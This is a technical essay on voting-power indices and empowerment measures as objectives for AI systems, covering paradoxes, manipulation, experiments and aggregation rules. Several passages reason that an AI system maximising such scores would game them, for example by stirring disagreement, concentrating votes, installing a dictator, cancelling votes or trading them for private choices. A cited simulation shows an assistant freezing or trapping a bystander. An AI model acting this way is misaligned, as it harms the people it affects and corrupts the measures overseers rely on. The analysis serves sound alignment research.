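In the second case, a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. If the interface is then rewired so that each request produces the other outcome, the person's chance of attaining either goal falls from 90 per cent to zero. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can infer the goal just as well. Similarly, a voting machine that reversed a dictator's ballot would reduce the dictator's chance of getting the outcome they wanted to zero without changing their empowerment.

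Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures when neither problem arises. They generated 1,000 groups of 50 random situations. In each situation, a person chooses among eight actions that lead to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome is a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 situations. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits.

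Empowerment and revelation picked the same best situation in 57.8 per cent of the groups, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. Random picks from 50 situations would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The situation with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The test also deliberately excluded the irrelevant switches and crossed wires that cause the worst failures.

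They also derive a second floor, which an observer can calculate from records of how people use a system. It compares how often people attain the goal they were pursuing with how often the same events would have satisfied a goal picked at random. Predictability alone doesn't raise this floor. A person without a vote who is equally likely to want either result gets the one they want half the time, whether the result is a coin toss or certain. A goal picked at random would also be satisfied half the time, so the floor is 0 bits in both cases. For A it is 0.663 bits.

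Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the second lower bound to monitor an AI system but advise against training the system on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The lower bound also requires reliable records of each person's goals, and it assumes that a person's goal affects events only through that person's own actions. That assumption fails for the voter with no power whose preferences always match a dictator's. If the two want each result half the time, the powerless voter always gets what they want, and the lower bound for them is one full bit, which Barry would have put down to luck.

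## Checking a measure for paradoxes, manipulation and fit with observed behaviour

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training an AI system on its own measurements, and their warning applies to every measure of influence. Since the 1970s, voting theorists have collected cases in which a power index moves in a surprising direction. Someone describing a committee can notice an odd score and discount it, but a system whose reward depends on the score has a reason to create the situation that produces it.

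What follows about AI systems is inference from the arithmetic, not observation of any system. Small examples without a named source are original calculations.

### Four paradoxes in small committees

The table gives a small example of each paradox, with two versions for mergers. The scores are for the member who gains or loses unexpectedly.

| Change | Rule | Whose score | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | A defect, according to Felsenthal and Machover? |
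|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new member joins | [5; 3, 2, 2] becomes [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | A two-vote member | 0.25 → 0.375 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.25 | No |
| The two-vote members quarrel | [5; 3, 2, 2] | Either of them | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.25 | Only of the way of modelling a quarrel |
| The largest member gives a vote to the second largest | [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] becomes [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1] | The giver | 0.563 → 0.5 | 0.474 → 0.5 | 0.55 → 0.5 | Yes |
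| The one-vote members merge | [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] becomes [6; 2, 2, 2] | The pair together | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.33 | 0.5 → 0.33 | No |
| The largest member takes over a small one | [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] | The largest member | 0.516 → 0.531 | 0.478 → 0.472 | 0.524 → 0.533 | Yes |

Adding a member can increase an existing member's voting power, an effect Steven Brams and Paul Affuso described in 1976. In [5; 3, 2, 2], the largest member has a veto. If a newcomer with one vote joins and the quota stays at five, the veto disappears and the two small members gain power, because they can now win with the newcomer's vote. The effect also occurs under simple majority, where it is harder to foresee. In [4; 3, 2, 2], any two members can win, so all three have equal power. A one-vote newcomer raises the majority to five, so the two small members can no longer win by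 themselves. The largest member's Banzhaf measure then rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

Felsenthal and Machover seem right to see nothing paradoxical in this, because the newcomer changes who needs whose votes, and every measure in the table reflects that. The effect also occurs in real committees. *Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) cites Brams and Affuso's finding that every enlargement of the European Council of Ministers they examined raised at least one existing member's score on one of the two indices. *The Paradox of New Members in the Council of Ministers* (Montero, 2007) also finds the paradox there in a standard model of legislative bargaining, and shows that a majority of members may favour enlargement.

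An AI system trying to raise one person's influence could therefore add members to the body. A second one-vote member in the 1958 council, with the quota still at 12, would have raised Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure from zero to 0.094. The gain is real if the newcomer votes independently. But other members can lose influence as a result, as in the first row, where the largest member's measure falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

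Brams modelled a quarrel by striking out every winning coalition that contains both quarrelling members. If B and C quarrel in [5; 3, 2, 2], where A has three votes and B and C have two each, this removes ABC and leaves AB and AC. A is then essential to two winning coalitions instead of three, while B and C are still essential to one each, so B's and C's shares rise. The Shapley–Shubik figure comes from also striking out the two orderings in which B and C both join before A.

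Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, repeat Felsenthal and Machover's objection that what remains may not be a voting rule at all. Here AB passes a proposal but ABC does not, so an extra supporter turns a win into a loss. Laruelle and Valenciano instead model a quarrel by making C's seat always count against B. A then has exactly one ally whatever B does, so A becomes a dictator and B's score falls from 0.25 to zero. They prove that in this model a member's Banzhaf measure and Shapley–Shubik index never rise when somebody quarrels with that member.

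Their proof covers changes to the voting rule. A quarrel usually changes how people vote but not the rule, and it can then raise voters' scores on a measure of how often they are pivotal in practice. Suppose three friends, A, B and C, decide by majority and always agree, so nobody is ever pivotal. If C starts to vote against A every time while B still agrees with A, every result becomes two to one, and A and B are pivotal in every vote. The average score of the three friends rises from zero to two thirds. Yet A has gained no influence, because if A switched, C would switch too and the result would stay the same.

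Gaining a loyal follower can lower a voter's measured power. In Laruelle and Valenciano's example of three voters under majority rule, voters 1 and 3 vote in favour and voter 2 votes against nine times in sixteen, while each of the other seven combinations occurs once in sixteen. Voter 1 is pivotal three quarters of the time. If voter 2 begins to copy voter 1, voter 1 wins every vote but is pivotal only a quarter of the time, because the calculation holds voter 2's vote fixed. An AI system rewarded for observed pivotal votes would therefore have an incentive to stir up disagreement and discourage people from following one another. A causal measure such as empowerment avoids this problem, provided the system's model of who follows whom is right.

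**A gift of votes.** In the third row, the gift leaves the three one-vote members powerless. The giver loses influence, since it is pivotal in eight combinations instead of nine, but its share rises because the total for all members falls from 19 to 16.

Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, call this paradox crippling. Holler and Napel (2004) quote Felsenthal and Machover's verdict that the rescaled Banzhaf index "must, at best, be regarded as seriously flawed". The Shapley–Shubik index and the unrescaled Banzhaf measure are both immune to the paradox. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that a single transfer of weight can never make the giver pivotal more often, however the members vote. They distinguish this from general reshuffles, in which a member who loses votes may become pivotal more often because of transfers among the others.

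A system that maximised a person's Banzhaf index might do so by giving away some of that person's votes, and the index would rise most when the transfer destroyed third parties' influence. Any score expressed as a share has the same problem, because it can be raised by reducing everyone else's influence as well as by increasing the person's own.

When two members of a four-member body that decides by unanimity merge, their combined share of the total voting power falls from half to a third. Felsenthal and Machover don't accept that a bloc must be at least as powerful as the sum of its members' separate powers. Following them, Abizadeh and Vetta give two reasons: members of a bloc lose the freedom to vote separately, and an extra ally usually adds less to a large group than to a small one.

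Merging doesn't change the combined unrescaled Banzhaf measure of the pair in the table, or of any other pair. This follows from a counting step in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014). A bloc of three or more can have less than the sum of its members' measures, as France, Germany and Belgium would have had, or more. For example, if the only three members of a body that requires unanimity merge, their combined measure rises from 0.75 to 1.

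Felsenthal and Machover insist that a bloc should be at least as powerful as its strongest member was alone. The rescaled Banzhaf index violates this condition in the last row of the table, where the largest member absorbs a vote and becomes pivotal more often, but its share falls slightly. The other two measures always meet the condition.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a measure is good. Laruelle and Valenciano found that even success, which doesn't separate power from luck, passes every version of the gift, merger and quarrel tests. Failing them doesn't always mean a measure is bad, either. Montero (2014), in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, shows that the equilibrium of a well-known bargaining model breaks several of the conditions that Felsenthal and Machover consider essential. If rational bargainers can end up with paradoxical shares,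 a measure of shares may have to be paradoxical too, but this doesn't justify paradoxes in a measure of influence.

### Splitting a member under false names

A member can try to gain power by reversing the merger in the table and dividing their votes between two identities. Aziz and colleagues study this manipulation, which is hard to detect in an anonymous online system. In [6; 2, 2, 2], if one member splits into two identities with one vote each, their combined share rises from a third to a half on both indices. The effect depends heavily on the quota. With a quota of 5, the same split cuts the share from a third to a quarter on the Banzhaf index and a sixth on the Shapley–Shubik index. With a quota of 4, it makes no difference.

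The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices can disagree about whether a member gains or loses power by splitting its votes. If the two-vote member in [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] splits into two one-vote members, the combined Shapley–Shubik share falls from 0.40 to 0.33, while the combined Banzhaf share rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a member's share on either index, but a badly chosen split in a body of ten can reduce a Shapley–Shubik share by a factor of 5.5. They also prove that deciding whether a member can gain by splitting is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large case, and they regard this as a barrier to manipulation. In practice the barrier is low, because the problem is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and random sampling can estimate the effect of a split in other cases. It would hardly hinder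 a capable AI system working on an ordinary committee.

Splitting one voter into two leaves the total unrescaled Banzhaf measure unchanged, for the same reason that merging two voters does. Larger splits can inflate the total. Someone who decides alone has a measure of 1. If that person registers as three voters who decide by majority, each has a measure of one half and the total is 1.5. With 101 identities the total is about 8, though the person still decides everything. A system that added up the scores of all registered voters could therefore raise the sum without giving anybody more influence. The total is inflated because the calculation treats the identities as independent voters.

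Gafni and colleagues similarly note that identities voting as a bloc have no more influence than their owner had, so splitting matters mainly when money or other benefits are allocated according to the index. Their analysis allows any number of members to split at once, each into any number of identities. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the combined power of the members with several votes can never exceed twice their combined share of the votes. They can still gain a lot by splitting if they start from a low score. For example, suppose one member has nine votes, nine others have one vote each, and decisions must be unanimous. The large member has a tenth of the power, and splitting into nine identities with one vote each raises this to a half, which is its share of the votes.

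The Banzhaf index has no such ceiling. In Gafni and colleagues' example, one member has 3,200 votes and 64,000 members have one vote each, under majority rule. The large member holds about 4.8 per cent of the votes but has almost all the power on the Banzhaf index because, as with Sun Life's largest shareholder, small voters who vote by coin flip almost never split unevenly enough to outvote it. On the Shapley–Shubik index the same member has about 5 per cent of the power, close to its share of the votes.

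Splitting would take away most of this member's power, since 3,200 separate votes have only a twenty-first of it. An AI system that maximised its user's Banzhaf index would instead collect votes. Persuading 3,200 people to sign over their votes to one user would raise that user's index from almost nothing to almost 1. The Shapley–Shubik ceiling guards against such exaggeration, but only when existing votes are divided. In a body that gives every new account its own vote, false names also add votes, so the large holder's share grows with each account.

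Gafni and colleagues also conjecture that splitting never reduces the large members' combined Shapley–Shubik power by more than half. An exhaustive search of small cases supports this, but they have no proof.

### Voting blocs as a prisoner's dilemma

People can also form blocs openly and keep their own opinions. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies blocs whose members first vote among themselves and then cast all their votes for the side that won. In a body of nine under simple majority, with everyone flipping a fair coin, the results are:

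| Arrangement | Member of a bloc | Voter outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

The 0.391 is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that the other two members of the bloc disagree, so that the third decides how the bloc votes, which is 1/2. The second is the probability that the bloc's three votes decide the result, which is 50/64 because they do so unless the six outsiders split five to one or six to none.

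Forming a bloc helps its members but hurts everyone else by more in total. The six outsiders can then raise their own score from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming two blocs of their own, which leaves all nine voters below the 0.273 they had with no blocs. Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. Here, unusually, joining forces is the selfish act. The three blocs aren't stable either, since they could merge and vote as nine individuals, which would return everyone to 0.273.

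Under coin-flip voting, voters' average chance of being pivotal is always highest without blocs. This is because a voter's chance of being on the winning side rises with their chance of being pivotal, and simple majority always puts as many voters as possible on the winning side. Blocs sometimes let a minority win. For example, if three blocs of three voters each vote as their internal majority decides, four yes votes can beat five no votes when two blocs have two yes votes each and the third has none.

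Gelman calculates that the best size for a single bloc is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or about 14 members in a body of 100. These results depend on coin-flip voting, which Gelman considers acceptable for legislatures but inappropriate for large electorates. When members' preferences differ, blocs form only if the voters are roughly balanced politically. The blocs are also voluntary, unlike the takeover in the first table. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *The whole and the sum of its parts*, also treat voluntary blocs and takeovers separately when they ask whether a bloc is worth forming.

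The dilemma could reappear among AI assistants. If nine people each had an assistant that worked to raise its own user's voting power, the assistants could organise them into three blocs and leave everybody at 0.250. A single system that maximised average voting power would instead try to dissolve blocs, such as political parties and trade unions. People join those for many reasons besides their chance of casting a decisive vote.

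### What people earned in the laboratory

Montero and colleagues tested the new-member paradox with 160 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham. In each round, groups of three or four students divided 120 points. Any student could post a proposal on everyone's screen, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect. Each of the 12 sessions had ten rounds, with new groups and new seats each round so that nobody could build up a reputation. The students earned about £12 on average.

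Montero and colleagues used the same three voting rules as Brams and Affuso. They measured a seat's power by its average earnings and compared those earnings with the points each index predicted.

| Rule | Seat | Shapley–Shubik prediction | Banzhaf prediction | Earned, all rounds | Earned, last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | Three votes | 80 | 72 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| | Two votes | 20 | 24 | 19.7 | 14.4 |
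| [4; 3, 2, 2] | Three votes | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| | Two votes | 40 | 40 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | Three votes | 50 | 50 | 59.7 | 68.9 |
| | Two votes | 30 | 30 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| | One vote | 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

Both versions of the paradox appeared. When the newcomer ended the veto, the two-vote seats earned 27.3 points instead of 19.7. When the newcomer joined the evenly balanced committee, the three-vote seat earned 59.7 points instead of 46.2. The second result is more informative because the nucleolus predicted that the original members would be unaffected.

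The indices were much worse at predicting amounts. In the enlarged committee, the three-vote member earned more than every index predicted, and the newcomer earned almost nothing. The two-vote members and the newcomer formed an alliance in only 8 of 160 games, but the possibility of that alliance seems to have limited what the three-vote member could demand. In a winning pair, the three-vote member took about 69 points in the enlarged committee, compared with 98 in the last round of the committee with a veto. This supports counting unused options in measures of power.

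The students learned over the rounds. The number of groups that shared the points equally among all members fell from 17 of 48 in the first round to 2 in the last, while the number in which an alliance of the smallest workable size formed rose from 22 to 41. When the strong seat had a veto, its earnings grew over the early rounds and then settled.

Players also seem to have recognised fairly well that the extra vote is worthless in [4; 3, 2, 2]. The three-vote player earned significantly more than one of the two-vote players but about the same as the other. The two-vote players differed only in their number on the screen, yet player 2 joined pairs that split the payoff equally more than twice as often as player 3. The labelling may therefore explain part of the extra vote's apparent advantage.

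Other experiments have had mixed results on how much players earn. Montero and colleagues note that Murnighan and Roth (1977) also found a veto player's average earnings close to the Shapley–Shubik prediction, while Kagel, Sung and Winter (2005) found that a veto player got much less than in the bargaining equilibrium. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, supported the new-member effect with a bargaining model and a second experiment.

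These experiments measured how subjects bargained over shares of a prize, so they don't show whether the Banzhaf measure correctly predicts how often someone decides a yes-or-no vote. Because of the learning effect, an AI system would underestimate a veto's value if it relied on people's first attempts at bargaining.

### Delegated votes in the German Pirate Party

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyses real yes-or-no votes from LiquidFeedback, an online platform used by Germany's Pirate Party. Members could vote on proposals themselves or delegate their vote to another member, who could pass it on. They could take back a delegated vote at any time. The data covered 13,836 users and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals between August 2010 and November 2013.

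A few people, whom Kling and colleagues call super-voters, received many delegations, though only 38 users ever had more than 100. Before the delegation, delegates and their delegators had voted the same way only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for random pairs.

Kling and colleagues measured both the potential power of delegates and the power they exercised. A delegate had potential power in a vote if the other votes fell short of the required majority and the delegate's votes could make up the difference. A delegate exercised power if the result would have been different without their votes. Potential power grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes a delegate held, while exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, delegates reversed the result in about a third of the cases where they could have. Removing all delegated votes would have left 84.9 per cent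 of the results unchanged.

Delegates with many votes sided with the majority more often than ordinary users did. Kling and colleagues call this a wise use of power and suspect that public voting and the threat of losing delegations encouraged it. They don't assume this behaviour will last, so they judged the indices by potential power.

Both classical indices understated the potential power of the strongest delegates, and the gap widened as their votes increased. The indices assume that yes and no votes are equally likely, but the average user approved about 71 per cent of proposals, and a proposal typically needed two thirds to pass. Totals were therefore close to the threshold far more often than they would be if yes and no were equally likely.

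Kling and colleagues tried three replacement indices that include the bias towards yes. The beta index gives each voter a separate, randomly drawn tendency to approve. In the regression index, delegates with more votes are more likely to approve. The beta2 index is the Shapley–Shubik index with a yes bias. It gives all voters the same tendency to approve a given proposal, drawn from the distribution that fits the users' approval rates.

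| Index | Voters' tendencies | Error in average power | Error on individual votes (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Independent | 1.320 | 297.9 |
| Beta | Independent, biased to yes | 2.220 | 227.8 |
| Regression | Independent, biased to yes | 2.266 | 232.0 |
| Shapley–Shubik | Shared | 0.903 | 78.6 |
| Beta2 | Shared, biased to yes | 0.627 | 76.6 |

Lower values are better in both columns. The shared tendency made much more difference than the bias, which agrees with the evidence from elections that voters move together. The comparison favours the beta2 index, because Kling and colleagues estimated the bias from the same voting history they used to test the index. Its lead over the plain Shapley–Shubik index on individual votes is also small.

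The two indices that assume independent voters with a bias towards yes overstated the delegates' power. This result is relevant to the adaptive index of de Raaij and colleagues, which also assumes that voters are independent and say yes about as often as the quota requires. That index may still be better for setting weights, but the Pirate Party's records do not support using it as a forecast.

*Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) extends the Banzhaf measure to delegated voting before anyone knows who will delegate to whom. It still assumes that voters decide by coin flip, and that those who delegate choose at random among the delegates open to them. These assumptions suit comparisons of delegation rules, but an AI system that used coin-flip voting to watch for concentrations of power on a platform like the Pirate Party's would underestimate the power of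 those who held the most. If it counted only the results that delegates had actually reversed, it would miss about two thirds of the occasions when they could have reversed one.

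## Combining individual influence in an AI system's objective

When an AI system serves many people, its actions usually raise some people's influence and lower other people's. To let it compare actions, its designers have to choose a rule that combines everyone's influence scores into one number. The obvious rule is to add the scores.

### Three ways to run a committee of five

Suppose the system can give five members one vote each, use the earlier rule [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], or let one member decide alone. The table gives the total of the members' scores under each arrangement, assuming everyone votes by coin flip.

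| Arrangement | Sum of Banzhaf measures | Sum of Shapley–Shubik indices | Sum of capacities in bits, other votes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1.875 | 1 | 0.52 |
| One member with three votes | 1.375 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dictator | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of the Banzhaf measures is higher with equal votes than under the weighted rule or a dictator. A member gets the result they voted for with probability ½ + β/2, so a larger sum means that, on average, more members get the result they voted for. That average is 3.44 of the five with equal votes, 3.19 under the weighted rule and 3 under a dictator. The Shapley–Shubik indices add up to one under every rule, so their sum can't be used to rank the rules.

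The dictatorship has the highest total empowerment in bits, so an AI system that maximized the sum of the five members' empowerment would abolish the vote and put one person in charge. If it instead calculated each member's empowerment after the others had voted, the average number of bits would equal β. The sums would again be 1.875, 1.375 and 1, and the dictatorship would come last.

### Why the sum of bits favours a dictator

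A yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information about the five ballots together. If the votes are independent, the information it gives about each ballot separately adds up to at most one bit.

To see why, suppose an observer who knows the result learns the ballots one at a time. The information the result gives about all five ballots is the information it gives about the first, plus the information it gives about the second once the first is known, and so on. Because the ballots are independent, knowing earlier ones never reduces the information the result gives about a later one. With equal votes, for example, the result gives 0.104 bits about B's vote, and 0.124 bits if the observer already knows A's. The five separate figures therefore add up to at most the total for all five ballots, which is one bit.

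A dictator reaches the limit because the result completely reveals the dictator's vote. With equal votes, the result still carries one bit of information about the ballots, but only 0.52 bits are about individual votes. The rest is about combinations of votes, such as whether at least three of the five members voted yes.

In a large electorate with equal votes, each capacity is about β²/(2 ln 2) and β² is about 2/(πn), where n is the number of voters. The sum is therefore

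n × 2/(πn) × 1/(2 ln 2) = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46 bits

however many people vote. The limit doesn't apply when the other votes are known, because the calculation then counts the same bit several times. In a 3–2 vote, each of the three winners could have changed the result, so each has one bit of empowerment over a decision that contains only one.

The limit also follows from the Banzhaf measures, because their squares add up to at most one under any rule where an extra yes vote never turns a yes decision into a no. *Dictators are most informative* (Vu and Tran, 2026) sets out the standard tools for analysing yes-or-no functions, which imply this bound. The sum of squares is 0.70 with equal votes, 0.83 under the weighted rule and 1 under a dictator. Capacity is roughly proportional to β², so it ranks the three rules in the same order.

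Adding up members' scores favors unequal influence if each score rises faster and faster with influence, because shifting influence from a weak member to a strong one raises the strong member's score more than it lowers the weak member's. *Canalizing Boolean Functions Maximize the Mutual Information* (2012) proves that the mutual information between one input and the output rises this way with influence when the overall chance of a yes is fixed.

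Measuring the committee as a whole instead of adding up individuals doesn't remove the bias toward dictatorship. Suppose a clerk misrecords each ballot with some fixed probability. Kumar and Courtade (2013), in *Which Boolean Functions are Most Informative?*, conjectured that no yes-or-no rule lets the result and the faulty record share more information than a dictatorship does. Vu and Tran proved this in 2026, and a second team independently found a different proof. A designer who chose this shared information as an objective would therefore get a dictator again. For example, if the clerk gets one ballot in ten wrong, the record and the result share 0.53 bits under a dictator and 0.43 bits with five equal votes.

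### Deriving a fairer total

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that favours the weak. They use goal-attainment power, I, instead of channel capacity, and list conditions that the combined score P should meet. These conditions determine the formula almost completely.

The first requirements are that the combined score P depend only on the individuals' scores, not on who has which, and that it rise whenever one person's score rises. People whose scores are the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, P must then be an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(I), with one term for each person's score I.

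The next condition is that delaying everyone's goals equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Such a delay multiplies every chance of success by the same discount factor, so everyone loses the same number of bits. Apart from constants, the only functions f that meet this condition are 2^(ξI), I and −2^(−ξI), where ξ is a positive number.

Heitzig and Potham also require that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged, because the aim is to prevent disempowerment. The function f must therefore approach zero as I grows. The first two kinds grow without limit, which leaves only −2^(−ξI). Heitzig and Potham rule out the other two with a further condition, for example that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises P. That condition is unnecessary, because the requirement about people with unlimited power already produces a function that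 favours weaker people.

Finally, if there is only one person, their power over two unrelated matters must add up. This makes the outer function a logarithm:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum, where I is their power in bits, and a larger sum means a lower P. Someone with zero bits adds 1, someone with one bit adds 2^(−ξ), and someone with unlimited power adds 0.

The number ξ sets how strongly the formula protects a person's last bit, meaning their last choice between two certain outcomes. Losing it raises the sum by 1 − 2^(−ξ). If k other people have one bit each, even unlimited gains for all of them can lower the sum by at most k × 2^(−ξ), so they can't make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

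With ξ = 1, the lowest value Heitzig and Potham recommended in the 2025 version of their proposal, the formula protects a person's last bit against the gains of only one other person. If two others each went from one bit to slightly more than two, their combined gains would outweigh the loss of that last bit. Protecting one person against the gains of a million others requires a ξ of about 20.

### The aggregate applied to the committee

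Heitzig and Potham don't discuss voting, so the following scores are this report's own calculations. The calculations use an exponent of 2 on success probabilities and ξ = 1, ignore delay, and limit each member's goals to the two possible results of the vote. A member with Banzhaf measure β then adds 2/(1 + β)² to the sum.

| Arrangement | Sum over the five members | Aggregate P |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 5 × 1.06 = 5.29 | −2.40 |
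| One member with three votes | 0.57 + 4 × 1.58 = 6.89 | −2.78 |
| Dictator | 0.50 + 4 × 2 = 8.50 | −3.09 |
| No vote, result announced in advance | 5 × 1 = 5.00 | −2.32 |

Equal votes rank highest, followed by the weighted rule and then the dictator. Simply adding up the members' goal-attainment power gives the same order, with totals of −0.41, −1.83 and −3, so inequality aversion isn't the reason for the ranking. Goal-attainment power rises ever more slowly as β grows, whereas capacity rises ever faster. The logarithm in the individual score therefore already prevents the system from preferring a dictator.

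The last row shows a more serious problem: the aggregate ranks an announced result above every kind of vote, because it inherits goal-attainment power's bias towards predictable results. Adding "the matter is still undecided" as a third goal, as Heitzig and Potham's requirements suggest, changes the scores but not the ranking.

Lowering the exponent on the success probabilities helps only in small groups. In the committee of five, equal votes score higher than an announced result if the exponent is below about 1.85. But β shrinks as the electorate grows, so for any fixed exponent above 1, cancelling the vote scores higher once the electorate is large enough.

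### How coin-flip voting returns

To estimate a person's chance of attaining a goal, an AI system needs to predict what everyone else will do. Heitzig and Potham's system doesn't know other people's goals, so it averages their behaviour over all the goals they could have. In a yes-or-no vote, each of the others could want the proposal to pass or fail. If the system gives every combination of these goals equal weight and expects people to vote for what they want, it treats each of their votes as a fair coin flip. This is the Banzhaf assumption, and here it results from the decision not to guess what people want.

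This may be harmless in a committee of five, but in a large electorate it greatly overstates each person's chance of being pivotal, as the election data showed.

The result also depends on how the designers list the goals. Suppose the proposal is to build a road, and the possible goals are a shorter journey to work, more trade for local shops and lower taxes. The road would serve two of the three goals, so the system would expect each person to vote yes with probability 2/3. In a referendum with a million voters, this makes the chance of a tie smaller than 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the system would treat every vote as worthless.

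Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They suggest, as one alternative, treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list of goals. But then the balance depends on how finely the model describes what happens after a yes and after a no.

They also suggest giving the goals unequal weights and updating these as the system learns about people. Weights that let many people's goals shift together could produce realistic probabilities of being pivotal. But the system would then need beliefs about what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

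### An assistant that harms a bystander

A committee shares one result, whereas people in the same building mostly pursue separate goals and get in each other's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates the second situation with three agents on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point on reaching it and then get a new goal. An assistant moves boxes that can block their way.

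Yang and colleagues trained one version of the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither version took the bystander into account. The empowerment estimate measured how much a person's next move affects where they are three steps later if everyone otherwise moves at random. It is therefore the information conveyed by random moves, not the full channel capacity.

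The bystander counted as disempowered if their empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
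| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal froze the bystander because it treated them as a nuisance. The empowerment estimate already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant using it had less to gain from freezing them. If this is right, the assumption about how other people behave, which has a large effect on voting scores, also affected how the assistant treated the bystander.

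The percentages don't show how often assistants would harm bystanders in other settings. The program that generated the layouts deliberately boxed the user in at the start, on a very small grid, so the assistant always had boxes to move out of the way.

Yang and colleagues then tried the simplest remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, in which a person had to collect a key before entering the goal square. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more points and the user significantly fewer.

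Adding the two scores therefore helped in about half the cases, and it left the user worse off. Two people on a grid don't share a single outcome, so both can gain bits, and the one-bit limit that makes a dictator attractive doesn't apply. But a plain sum still lets a large gain for one person outweigh a total loss for another. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and note that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. They add that with many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

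### A vote against a light switch

An AI system may be able to give a person more private choices by reducing their voting power, or the reverse. In a referendum with a million coin-flipping voters, one vote gives a person about 5 × 10⁻⁷ bits of empowerment. A new, working light switch gives them one bit. A system that maximised a person's empowerment would therefore give up their vote in about two million such referendums to provide one light switch.

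The comparison is even worse for a system that adds up everyone's bits. All the votes in a large referendum total only 0.46 bits, so the system would value one person's light switch above the whole electorate's control over the result.

Goal-attainment power gives votes more weight. A vote is worth 2 log₂(1 + β), or about 0.0023 bits, compared with having no vote while others decide by coin flip. A switch that lets someone choose between two certain outcomes they might want is still worth 430 votes.

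These scores measure how many outcomes a person can bring about and how reliably, but not how much the outcomes matter or how many people they affect. A decisive vote changes the result for a million people. Multiplied by the chance of being pivotal, that is an average of 800 people affected per vote under coin-flip voting, but only one if every yes share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Counting the people affected would make a vote look more valuable only under some assumptions about the other voters. It would also reward power over other people, which Basteck and Lojkine separate from power over one's own outcome.

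### Possible remedies

Raising ξ, which strengthens inequality aversion, protects people who would lose influence while others gain. It does not discourage the system from offering every citizen a light switch in exchange for their vote. Everyone's total score rises in that trade, so P rises whatever the value of ξ, even though the citizens lose the ability to decide something together. The same is true of any aggregate that depends only on individual scores and rises with each of them.

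A high ξ also lets the weakest people dominate the total. At ξ = 20, one person with zero bits adds as much to the sum as a million people with one bit each. The system may then spend most of its effort on that person, even if it can do little for them.

At any ξ, each extra person with limited power adds to the sum and so lowers P. With ξ = 1, five people with one bit of power each give P = −1.32, and six give P = −1.58. A system that maximised P would therefore have a reason to prefer a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, to cause difficulties when their method is used on a very large scale.

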